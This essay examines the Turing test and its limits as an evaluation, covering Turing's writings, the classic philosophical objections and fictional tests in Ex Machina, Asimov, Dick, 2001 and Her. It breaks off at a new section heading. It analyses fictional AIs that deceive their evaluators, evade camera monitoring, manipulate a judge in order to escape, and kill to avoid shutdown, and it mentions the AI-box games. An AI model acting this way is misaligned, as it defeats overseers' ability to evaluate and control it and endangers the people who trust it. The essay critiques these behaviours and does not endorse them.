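# Persuasive AI and Its Judges: The Turing Test in Fiction and Its Limits as an Evaluation

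## What is the Turing test, and what was it meant to show?

In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges written messages with hidden partners and then has to say which is a person and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, under the name of the imitation game, as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, programmers have held public contests based on it, and writers and film-makers have borrowed it. In the film *Ex Machina*, for example, a young programmer has to judge a robot. Some present-day AI systems have passed versions of the test.

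The Turing test is unusual because its result is a person's opinion, and the machine's task is to influence that opinion. An evaluator (the person or body that uses tests to decide what people can rely on a system to do) needs to know what such an opinion is evidence for.

### The party game and the machine

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing thought it would be absurd to take these from ordinary usage, since an opinion poll could then settle the question, so he proposed a game instead.

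The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he may claim that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the real woman and that the other player is lying, but this doesn't help, because the man can write the same thing.

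The players type all their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, a machine that sends text down a wire, so that their voices play no part in the game. Turing also valued typing because it separates a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human, and he did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

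A machine then takes the part of A. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman, and wrote that this question replaces the original one. Later in the paper he gave part B to a man and asked whether one particular digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable programme, could play part A satisfactorily. He could ask about a single computer because digital computers are universal, meaning that any of them can mimic any other given enough storage and time.

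Some commentators conclude from the opening pages of Turing's paper that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks this unlikely. In his introduction to the paper, he points to its later wording and to a 1951 talk in which Turing spoke of imitating a brain. Most people now have in mind a three-party test, in which the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must pick the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one partner.

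Turing chose conversation partly because of his opponents. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that he had been content with chess as a testing ground until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. They were not impressed by chess because it follows fixed rules. They wanted to see a command of human language, and Turing took up that demand in his game.

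### The prediction about five minutes and 70 per cent

In the paper's most quoted sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The machine then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 digits.

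Turing's forecast implies that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. He was estimating how far programming would have come by about 2000, and he did not specify in the forecast how well a machine has to do to pass. People often treat the 30 per cent figure as the test's pass mark, and some writers have reversed the figures and credited Turing with predicting that machines would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

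The closest thing to a pass mark is the comparison with the party game. On Copeland's reading, which *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) also follows, the baseline is how often interrogators choose wrongly when the players are a man and a woman. In an invented example, interrogators choose wrongly in 40 out of 100 such games. A machine that brings about 30 wrong choices in 100 would fulfil Turing's forecast but fall short of the baseline. If interrogators chose wrongly in only 20 of the games between people, the same machine would have done better than the man.

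Two years later, in a radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked Turing how long it would be before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing said at least 100 years, much longer than his estimate for the easier contest. He seems to have expected programs to confuse an ordinary person for a few minutes well before any could withstand unlimited questioning.

### Pretence within the rules

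The machine's task includes pretence from the start. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, though a later passage suggests a purpose for it. There he considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

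Turing was more explicit in a radio discussion with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to the Turing Archive's catalogue record of the script, *AMT/B/6*. In the surviving text, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1952), Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. The jurors, who should not be experts on machines, question one hidden contestant at a time, and the contestant types its answers from a distant room. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes the contestant really is a man, so the jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time without thinking. A machine passes if it takes in "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

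Jurors may raise any subject and may make accusations, as a barrister does in court, such as that the contestant is only pretending to be a man. The machine may use all sorts of tricks to appear more human, such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that these rules would even let a machine dodge awkward questions by posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture.

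Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them good reasons. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to gain something by it. Deception in this sense doesn't require consciousness, so a simple program can do it.

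By these definitions, a machine that wins the imitation game has deceived its judge, because it wins by making the judge falsely believe that it is the human. It can do this with or without manipulation. One machine might win by discussing poetry well and another by appealing to the judge's pity. Under Turing's rules, both wins count equally.

### The judge's share in the verdict

Turing had tried out a version of the game before 1950. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he imagined a rather poor chess player whose opponent in another room is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules. The first player may find it hard to tell which one they are playing. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) notes that a human in this setup may come to resemble a machine, because the task leaves so little room for anything else.

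The 1948 report describes this game in a section titled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". Turing wrote there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may consider a machine intelligent, while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. He made the point again in 1952, telling his fellow speakers that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out, they stop calling the process thinking and regard it as a sort of donkey-work.

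*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) contrasts the usual reading of the test with one that Proudfoot bases on these remarks. Many philosophers take Turing to be a behaviourist, someone who identifies thinking with a certain kind of outward behaviour. Proudfoot holds that he treated intelligence as a response-dependent property. Colour is the standard example. On a simple theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. In the same way, a machine would count as intelligent if it appeared intelligent to an average interrogator under the conditions of the game.

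If the test records the observer's reaction, as this reading holds, then a cleverer or better-informed observer may react differently to the same machine. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) replies that Turing wanted a jury and repeated trials rather than one judge's verdict, which makes the test statistical. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' oddities, but it does less to correct biases that most people share, because these remain in the average however many trials the organisers hold.

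Copeland's introduction to the discussion by Turing and colleagues gives an example of a tendency that judges share. At a two-party contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human. In an earlier series of ten interviews involving Parry, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, judges made five mistakes, and four of these were taking a person for the program. Copeland attributes this to the judges' determination not to be fooled, which means the scores depended partly on their wariness and not only on the machines and people they were judging. He prefers the three-party test, where the judge knows that exactly one of the partners is human and so cannot avoid being fooled by calling both of them machines.

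The same concern explains the ban on experts, at least in part. Gonçalves argues that Turing expected experts to err in the opposite direction from the gullible, by explaining away whatever they could predict. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) adds the historical reason that Turing was challenging his critics' confidence in human superiority, and that an ordinary person who fails to spot the machine makes that challenge vivid. Neither reason is about finding the judge who is best at detecting machines, who would surely be an expert.

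### Can a machine pass without being intelligent?

Turing wrote of a "criterion", and Copeland finds no evidence in his text for the common claim that he defined thinking as success in the game. Turing also admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because its thinking differed too much from a man's, so losing proves little. The classic objections all describe ways a machine could win without being intelligent, or without having the kind of intelligence people had in mind.

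The philosopher Ned Block published the best-known version of one such objection in 1981, though Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made the point in 1956. In this thought experiment, a computer stores every conversation that could take place within the length of the test, with a sensible reply for the machine at every turn. When the judge types something, the computer finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. The number of entries is finite, so the machine is possible in principle. It would pass the test even though it only looks up replies.

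Copeland answers that Block's machine cannot exist in the actual world. A 100-character message in a 30-character alphabet can take more than 10¹⁴⁷ forms. Even if only one in a billion billion of these made sense, the table would need far more entries for the judge's first message than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰ by the usual estimate. Turing and colleagues touched on this difficulty in 1952, when Newman remarked that their machine would take thousands of millions of years to analyse every variation in chess, and Turing agreed that time was the real technical problem. Block's machine is therefore a counterexample to a definition of thinking, which would have to hold in every imaginable world, but not to a practical test.

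I think that is right as far as it goes, but it comes at a price.

Copeland's answer adds the premise that the machine is not a giant lookup table. The judge cannot learn this from the conversation, so it has to come from knowledge of how the machine was engineered.

John Searle introduced the Chinese room thought experiment in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the characters they prescribe, and passes them back. His answers convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape, so a program that passes the Turing test need not understand anything either.

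The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the question is whether the whole system of man, rules and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics continue to dispute that this settles what the larger system understands.

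Turing had already responded to a similar argument from Jefferson, who refused to equate a machine with a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing pointed out that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or merely learned it by heart, and he imagined a machine defending its choice of words in a sonnet. His response is a good reason to hold machines and people to the same standard, but it is less of an answer to Searle. Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so no further question from the judge could decide between him and his critics.

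In 1990, Robert French objected that the Turing test detects human experience more than intelligence. People recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". French imagined an interrogator who measures these effects in a sample of people the day before the test, then compares both contestants' responses with the results. He argued that this would expose a machine, because virtually the only way to acquire all these associations is to have lived in the world as people do.

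Copeland replies that the rules allow the interrogator only to ask questions, so equipment for timing reactions is not allowed. He adds that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds. Both points are fair, although typed questions could still probe many of the same associations. A different reply draws on what Gonçalves counts as a recent scientific discovery, that machines can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. If text carries many of the associations French had in mind, a machine can learn them without having lived a human life. French's method would then detect machines less reliably than he expected, and a humanlike answer would be weaker evidence of humanlike experience.

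The charge that the test rewards trickery draws on experience with real programs. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Some users believed they were talking to a person. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, attracted similar programs, and one of them, PC Therapist, won the first three contests. Gonçalves reports that in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford examined the game as a practical experiment and found it poorly designed. They complained that it aims at human conversational competence, which has no definition except passing the test. Such a contest gives programmers a reason to focus on fooling the judges, since a few well-chosen tricks are much easier to program than intelligence.

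Gonçalves defends Turing by separating his test from Weizenbaum's. Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse, and in a 1951 talk he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it developed into a form its makers had chosen in advance. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) similarly treats the game as a device for argument, whose conditions Turing kept changing between 1948 and 1952, rather than as a plan for a single experiment. This is persuasive as history, but it defends the test less well when someone runs it. Turing's remark is about how a machine acquires its abilities, and in the game itself he allowed delays, false sums and spelling mistakes. A judge who sees only typed text cannot tell whether a machine learned its answers or a programmer scripted them.

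### Four conclusions from a good conversation

After a good conversation with a machine, a judge might draw any of the following conclusions about it:

- it is humanlike, in that its messages resemble those of a person;
- it is intelligent, in that it can reason, learn and deal with unfamiliar questions;
- it is conscious, in that it has experiences of its own;
- it is trustworthy, in that people have good grounds to rely on it, because it is honest, competent at the task, and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

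Passing the Turing test is direct evidence that a machine can seem human, though only to those judges, in the time allowed and through typed conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a modern version of the experiment and describes it as a test of humanlikeness, and only indirectly of intelligence. Its judges paid more attention to a partner's personality and use of language than to logic or knowledge. Turing may have assumed that intelligence was the hardest part of seeming human. Computers now excel at arithmetic and chess, and people no longer treat those skills as signs of a person.

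Turing treated humanlike performance as evidence of thinking, but he was careful about inferring one from the other. In 1952 he suggested calling machines that pass the test "Grade A" to avoid begging the question, and said only that passing was "near enough" to thinking for the purposes of the discussion.

Turing did not offer the game as proof of consciousness. He granted that consciousness was somewhat mysterious, but held that people could answer his question without first solving the mystery. His reply to Jefferson shows that doubts about a machine's inner life resemble doubts about other people's, but not that a machine that passes the test has an inner life.

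Trustworthiness plays no part in Turing's argument. The game does not test whether the machine's statements are true, whether it could do any job outside the conversation, or how it behaves when no judge is present. Turing gave only the human player the role of telling the truth and helping the interrogator.

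## How do films and novels stage the testing of an artificial mind?

In Turing's game, the judge reads typed messages from strangers and loses nothing by answering wrongly. In novels and films, the judge usually meets the machine in person or lives alongside it, and someone's life or freedom depends on the verdict. *Ex Machina* (2014), which Alex Garland wrote and directed, consists almost entirely of one such evaluation. It ends with two deaths and a man locked in a house, and the evaluator's own design explains most of what goes wrong.

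### What Caleb thinks he is testing

Caleb Smith, a young programmer at a search-engine company called Bluebook, wins a week at the remote estate of the company's founder, Nathan Bateman, in a staff lottery. After Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement, Nathan tells him that he has built a robot, Ava, and that Caleb will be the human component in a Turing test. Ava has a woman's face and hands, but her transparent limbs show the machinery inside. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall in a series of sessions while Nathan watches on camera. Afterwards, often over drinks, Nathan asks him about her.

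In *Ex Machina*, Caleb objects that Turing's judge was not supposed to see the machine. Nathan answers that Ava would easily pass for human if Caleb only heard her voice, so he has set a harder test, which is whether Caleb feels that she is conscious even though he can see that she is a robot. Charles Rubin's essay on the film, "Mind Games" in *The New Atlantis*, adds that Caleb, unlike Turing's judge, has no human player to compare the machine with.

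Caleb also doubts conversation as a test. He compares it to testing a chess computer by playing chess with it, which shows whether the computer makes good moves but not whether it knows it is playing chess. Ava may likewise produce all the right signs of feeling without feeling anything. Nathan never properly answers him. When Caleb asks whether Nathan programmed her to flirt with him, Nathan denies it and adds that nature and upbringing programmed Caleb too. He would rather hear how Caleb feels about Ava and how Caleb thinks she feels about him.

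### What Nathan is testing, and what Ava wants

At the end of the week, Nathan says he was running a different experiment. He had shut Ava in to see whether she could escape by using Caleb, her only way out. He calls her a rat in a maze and says that to escape she would have to use "self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality, empathy". Nathan wanted to see whether Caleb would try to free her, not to get the opinion about her consciousness that Caleb had been working on all week. Film Inquiry's *Fantasy Science Pt. 2* therefore treats Caleb as part of the test rather than its examiner.

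Ava wants to get out. Caleb finds footage of an earlier model, Jade, who destroyed her own arms by beating them against the glass, and the marks are still on the glass when he talks to Ava. Ava tells him that she would like to stand at a busy city intersection and watch people, and she asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. Nathan regards her as one step towards a better model. Whatever Caleb reports, he has already decided to copy her mind, add new routines and partly format it, which will erase her memories.

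Nathan's housekeeper, Kyoko, also passes a test during the week, though no one announces it. She is a robot, but Caleb takes her for a human being until she peels the skin from her body in front of him. Nathan had told him that she speaks no English, which helps her much as posing as a foreigner could help a machine under Turing's rules. She never says a word, so she could not play the imitation game, but her situation is convincing. Caleb sees a submissive woman in the house of a rich and abusive man, and the sight is familiar enough that he does not look further. He is so shaken when he learns the truth that he cuts his arm open to check that he is human.

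### The faults in Nathan's design

Nathan rigged the lottery to choose Caleb. In *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review of the film for psychologists, Roess (2016) stresses that Nathan analysed what his employees did online and picked Caleb for his moral character and suggestibility, not his technical talent. He also designed Ava's looks around Caleb's taste in women, which he knew from Caleb's pornography searches. Turing proposed a jury, but Nathan uses one judge, chosen because he expected him to give in, so Caleb's reaction is very weak evidence of how anyone else would react. It serves Nathan's private purpose somewhat better, because one success proves that Ava can manipulate someone, though not that she could manipulate a person who was harder to persuade.

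Ava's survival depends on what Caleb comes to believe about her. If she likes him, she will be warm, ask about his life and confide in him. A clever Ava who felt nothing for him and only wanted to escape would do the same, because warmth is her best chance. Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and Nathan has arranged things so that Ava's friendliness is about equally likely under both. He knows this, because near the end he asks Caleb whether Ava likes him or is merely a machine that simulates liking, and then suggests that she may be pretending to like him because she sees him as a means of escape. Nathan could have reduced the problem by giving her a credible guarantee, before the sessions began, that she would be safe whatever their outcome.

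Caleb can also act on his sympathy. He gets Nathan drunk, steals his keycard and reprograms the security system so that the doors will open during a power failure. If he could only write a report, someone could have checked it before anything happened. His power to open the doors also makes his reports unreliable. The essay in The New Atlantis observes that once Caleb has decided to free Ava, he cannot speak honestly about his feelings for her without giving away the plan. From then on, he is lying to Nathan. Outside fiction, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has reported that he persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out when he played a confined AI in "AI box" games.

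Some of the most important conversations take place while Nathan's cameras are off. Ava can cause power cuts, and during one she tells Caleb that Nathan is a liar and not to trust him. She later explains that she causes the cuts so they can see how they behave when nobody is watching. An evaluator would want to see this behavior, but the cuts hide it and leave Ava alone with the judge, who now shares a secret with her and has a reason to feel he is on her side. Nathan eventually plants a battery-powered camera and discovers the escape plan, but Caleb suspected that he was watching and has already reprogrammed the doors, a day earlier than he had told Ava.

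The most serious fault is in what Nathan counts as success. If he had built ten equally intelligent robots and nine of them refused to deceive anyone, those nine would stay behind the glass. He would scrap them as failures and celebrate the tenth as the first true AI. Roess argues that because the test requires deceit and manipulation, any AI that passes it will have the amoral character of "an economist's rational agent". He adds that Nathan has the same character, and treats both Ava and Caleb as instruments.

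Ava had to deceive Nathan, but she did not strictly have to mislead Caleb. She could have told him truthfully that she was a prisoner and that Nathan was a liar who was going to erase her. Nathan had chosen Caleb for his "moral compass", so this appeal might have been enough to persuade him without manipulation. But Nathan's test gives a robot no reason to rely on the truth alone, because adding a feigned romance to a genuine grievance improves its chance of getting out. Nathan also lists manipulation among the abilities he was hoping to see.

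### The Garland test

Philosophers have taken up the test that Nathan describes to Caleb at the start, and they named it after the film's director, Garland. Garland told Scientific American that the idea for the film came to him while he was trying to understand the arguments in books on consciousness, including one by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. He said he also sent Shanahan the script to check. Shanahan (2015) then used Nathan's explanation as an epigraph to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*: "The real test is to *show* you she is a robot" and then "see if you still feel she has consciousness".

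Shanahan (2024) writes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that an AI passes the Garland test if a human ascribes consciousness to it while knowing that it is an artefact, and that the test is neutral about whether the artefact really is conscious. When *Ex Machina* came out, he told The Escapist that Caleb's test was "much better than the Turing Test". Caleb's test drops the pretence, since Ava never claims to be human, but it also removes any way to check the judge's answer. The organisers of an imitation game know which player is the machine, so they can say whether a judge was right, whereas nobody in *Ex Machina* can say whether Caleb is right about Ava's consciousness.

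In NeuroBanter's *Ex Machina* (2015), a review he first wrote for New Scientist, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called Nathan's version of the test "a test of the human, not of the machine", because what matters is whether Ava can make a conscious person feel that she is conscious. *Dangers Arise as AI Becomes Humanlike* (Seth, 2025) compares machines that pass the Garland test to visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer even to someone who has measured both. Seth expects such machines to keep seeming conscious in the same way, even to people who know they are dealing with a machine.

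Nathan asks what Caleb feels, whereas Shanahan's definition concerns what a person ascribes to the machine. These can differ, just as someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines sees a difference in length without believing it is there. A judge might have a strong sense of Ava's presence and still decline to call her conscious. Ava would then pass Nathan's version of the test but fail Shanahan's. Caleb goes from sensing Ava's presence to believing she is conscious, and then takes Nathan's keycard to help her escape.

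In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) distinguish versions of the test by how much the user knows. In the weak version, the user knows only that the system is artificial. In the strong version, the user also has a reasonable technical understanding of how it works. They then imagine an "anti-Garland test", in which the AI has to tell the user repeatedly that it is not conscious. The AI passes if the user concludes that it is conscious and trying to hide it. The user will then take every further denial as more evidence of consciousness, so nothing the system says can change the verdict.

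Pollak and his co-authors think current systems already pass the Garland test for a significant proportion of users. They also cite polling in which around 10 per cent of adults believed AI is already conscious. The poll is a rough guide at best, because it covers adults in general, including those who have spent little time with a chatbot, and measures only belief. Many more people could have felt that AI is conscious without believing it.

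Shanahan does not think a week of interviews could settle the matter. In both of his papers he argues that people cannot decide in advance whether an unfamiliar kind of being is conscious. They have to share a world with it and see what it does there. In the 2024 paper he adds that society then has to debate what they report, along with whatever scientists learn about how the being works. His example is the octopus, which British law has recognised as sentient since 2022, after years of observation by divers and a review of the scientific evidence. Ava qualifies for this kind of encounter because she has a body and acts on her surroundings, while Shanahan excludes chatbots that can only exchange text. But her conversations with one lonely man through a sheet of glass are only a very small start on the process he describes.

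### The dispute over the ending

On the last day the power fails, the doors open and Ava walks out of her room. Nathan catches her and breaks her arm, Kyoko stabs him in the back, and Ava takes the knife and kills him. She asks Caleb to wait, replaces her arm with one from an older model, covers herself with artificial skin, puts on a dress and leaves. Caleb is locked in and will probably starve. Ava takes the helicopter meant for him, and the last scene shows her at a city intersection among people who don't know what she is. Conscious Entities' review, *Ex Machina* (2015), leaves open whether the lesson is to treat AIs with respect or to beware of being taken in by them.

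On one reading, Ava is the manipulator Nathan selected for. A Philosopher's Blog describes her as a plausible android psychopath, one who understands what moves people but feels no compassion for them. In the blog's words, she "was able to pass the test until she no longer needed to pass it". If this is right, her kindness during the sessions was no guide to how she would treat people later, and nobody should rely on her once they have stopped being useful to her. Even if her makers were largely to blame, she would still be dangerous to deal with.

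Roess accepts the diagnosis but objects to the plot. He thinks a machine that had surpassed its creator would have kept its one ally. He appeals to simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, the strategies that do well generally return favours and forgive an occasional lapse. But Ava and Caleb will not meet repeatedly. She has no further use for him, and he is apparently the only living person who knows what she is. A purely selfish agent in her place would leave him behind, so the ending fits the character that Roess says the test selects for.

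Other viewers see Ava as a prisoner. Film Inquiry's article holds that she behaved exactly as any human prisoner would have, using the only tools she had. Garland has said in an interview that many people took the film for the story of an evil robot who murders two men and escapes, and that their reactions depended on what they brought to it. He thought of her as a conscious being who had to work out how to get out of a box. On this reading, her lies show little about her general character, just as deceiving a kidnapper wouldn't make a hostage a dishonest person. She might be truthful among people who didn't threaten her, but nobody knows, because Nathan only observed her as a captive.

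Reading Ava as a prisoner explains her deception and Nathan's death, but it explains her treatment of Caleb less well. Confluence's *Are you a good person?* suggests that viewers forgive Ava for killing her oppressor but find it hard to see her as human because she abandons her ally. The essay also points out a double standard, since Nathan behaves worse than anyone and nobody doubts that he is human. Perhaps Ava had reason to fear Caleb, because he worked for the company, had been her examiner until the day before, and might not have kept her secret. Even so, she leaves a man who trusted her locked in.

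Feminist readings of *Ex Machina* start with the male characters. Nathan builds robots that look like attractive young women and keeps the discarded bodies in his bedroom. The *Ex Machina* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares them to the dead wives of Bluebeard, whose name resembles that of Nathan's company, and treats the film as Ava's story more than Caleb's. The critic Nick Jones argues that the film equates women with machines to criticise that equation and the masculine culture behind it. Caleb is much gentler than Nathan, but he sees Ava as a damsel in distress and himself as her rescuer, and assumes she will want to be with him afterwards. He makes no plans to rescue Kyoko. If his belief in Ava's affection came mainly from his own wishes, then he partly deceived himself, and by leaving without him Ava refused him something he had no right to expect.

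The blame falls on Ava's character, her captivity or Caleb's own assumptions, depending on the reading, but on every reading he could not safely rely on what she said while she needed him. She told him that she would like to go on a date with him and let him believe that they would leave together. The readings differ about what she would be like once she no longer needed him, and the film ends before showing which is right.

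### From manipulation to consciousness

Nathan believes that the escape proves his case, and asks what "true AI" could be if this isn't it. This is a fairly good argument that Ava is intelligent, because she had to work out what Caleb wanted, keep a plan going for several days and hide it from a suspicious man who controlled the building. Her plan got the door open, which is harder to dismiss than a good impression in an interview. But Nathan made the task as easy as he could by choosing Caleb, so the escape is weaker evidence of how far her abilities go.

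But Nathan switches between intelligence and consciousness, and the argument for consciousness is much weaker. It depends on "empathy", a word in his list that can mean either recognising what another person feels or sharing and caring about it. Manipulation requires only the first. A Philosopher's Blog calls the ability to read people and use them "Manipulative Intelligence", and finds plenty of it in Ava but no compassion. A machine could in principle acquire this skill by learning how different words and expressions affect people, and nothing in that description requires it to have experiences.

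Nathan has a case that Ava's behaviour is evidence of consciousness, but her deceit does not strengthen it. One commenter on the Conscious Entities review thought that a machine would probably have to be conscious to behave as Ava does, and anyone who believes that such flexible behaviour requires consciousness will agree. Ava would be equally good evidence if she showed the same insight and told Caleb the truth, so Nathan did not need to choose a test that rewards lying.

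Ava's training also counts against him. Nathan taught her facial expressions using footage from people's hacked phone cameras. A smile is normally a sign of pleasure because people tend to smile when they are pleased, but a machine built to reproduce the smile could do so without the pleasure. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* devotes a chapter to this "mimicry argument." The argument shows only that Ava's resemblance to conscious people is weak evidence that she is conscious, not that she lacks consciousness.

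Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* argues that a proposed test called the ACT is useful only to an examiner who is sceptical enough to doubt that an AI is conscious and credulous enough to change their mind after hearing it talk. To pass, the AI would have to talk fluently about ideas such as ghosts and souls that it had arrived at on its own. People who think that consciousness requires a biological brain will not be persuaded, and enthusiasts don't need the test. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan avoids this problem by searching his employees' data for a suitable examiner, and he chooses Caleb.

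Shortly before she leaves the house, Ava smiles when nobody is there to see it. Garland regards this as the best sign of her inner life in the film, since she has no one left to persuade. It is certainly better evidence than anything she did in the sessions, though a sceptic could reply that a machine trained on millions of human expressions might smile out of habit.

### Conduct and reflexes

Isaac Asimov's short story "Evidence" (1946) poses a problem for viewers who think Ava's conduct counts against her humanity, because in it a man comes under suspicion for behaving too well. Stephen Byerley is a lawyer running for mayor. His opponent, Francis Quinn, claims that he is a robot, on the grounds that no one has ever seen him eat, drink or sleep. Asimov's robots must obey three laws. They may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, they must obey human orders unless this would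 cause harm, and they must protect themselves unless this would break one of the other laws.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, explains that Byerley's behaviour could prove he is human but not that he is a robot. If he breaks one of the laws of robotics, he is human. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot or simply a very good man, because decent people also avoid hurting others, respect proper authority and look after themselves. Byerley refuses a physical examination as a matter of civil rights, so the voters can judge him only by his behaviour.

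A heckler then publicly challenges Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does. This convinces the voters that Byerley is human, and they elect him. Calvin later remarks that a robot could have struck the blow without breaking the first law if the heckler was also a robot. She never finds out, and she doesn't much mind, because she thinks such a robot would make an excellent official. Her attitude is reasonable if the laws bind him, because the voters could then trust a robot Byerley at least as much as a human one. But his good behavior so far doesn't show that the laws bind him, since a man who wanted to be mayor would also have behaved well.

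In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the bounty hunter Rick Deckard identifies androids by their involuntary reactions rather than by their talk or conduct. The androids converse as well as people do, so he uses the Voigt-Kampff test (spelled Voight-Kampff in *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of the book). He fixes a disc to the subject's cheek to detect blushing and shines a beam of light into the eye to measure muscle tension. He then describes a series of scenes, many involving cruelty to animals, which are so rare in the novel that caring for them has become a moral duty. Deckard checks whether the subject reacts and how quickly, and the content of the answers hardly matters.

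In the novel, Deckard tests Rachael Rosen at the company that makes the androids. The readings indicate that she is an android, but the company's head replies that she is a human who grew up on a spaceship, away from animals. For a while Deckard believes his test has failed. As he packs up, he mentions that his briefcase is made of the skin of human babies. The needles jump a moment too late, and from that delay he knows she is an android, whereas he would have let her go if he had relied on the conversation.

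A Philosopher's Blog objects that a machine could pass such a test by knowing the right answers to give. This objection is much stronger against a questionnaire than against the Voigt-Kampff apparatus, because knowing that one ought to be horrified doesn't produce a blush at the right moment. But the apparatus works only as long as the manufacturer cannot build that reaction into the machine, and only if every human being has it. A bounty hunter kills those who fail, and characters in the novel worry that these would include some psychiatric patients with blunted emotions.

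### A clean record and no test at all

When the audience first meets HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), everyone already trusts it. In a calm and pleasant voice, HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake or distorted information. The interviewer asks the astronaut Dave Bowman whether HAL has real feelings. Bowman says that it acts as if it does, that its makers designed it that way to make it easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

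HAL then predicts that a part of the ship's antenna system will fail. The astronauts fetch the part and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth reports that HAL has made an error. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error, in the same voice as before. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and nearly kills Bowman.

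HAL's record was genuine, as far as anyone in the film knows, but it came from situations in which the crew and the computer wanted the same thing, and it didn't show what HAL would do if the crew proposed to switch it off. A recorded message at the end of the episode reveals that HAL alone had known the real purpose of the voyage and had kept it from Bowman and Poole without any change in manner. The only useful warning came from the second computer, which had the same data and didn't need to keep the crew's trust.

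In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), nobody sets out to evaluate the machine. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man, installs a new operating system. It asks him a few questions, including one about his mother, then names itself Samantha and starts to organise his life. He talks to it through an earpiece and falls in love. Seth's NeuroBanter review counts *Her* among the films that draw on the Turing test, but Theodore always knows he is talking to a machine. His situation is closer to the Garland test, although he doesn't know he is a judge.

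Theodore spends more time with Samantha than Caleb does with Ava, and the attachment appears to be mutual, but he knows very little about her. Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people while she talks to him, and is in love with 641 of them, but he assumes he is the only one. She has not lied to him about this, because he doesn't ask until an update takes her offline for a few minutes and frightens him.

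## What happens when real systems take the test?

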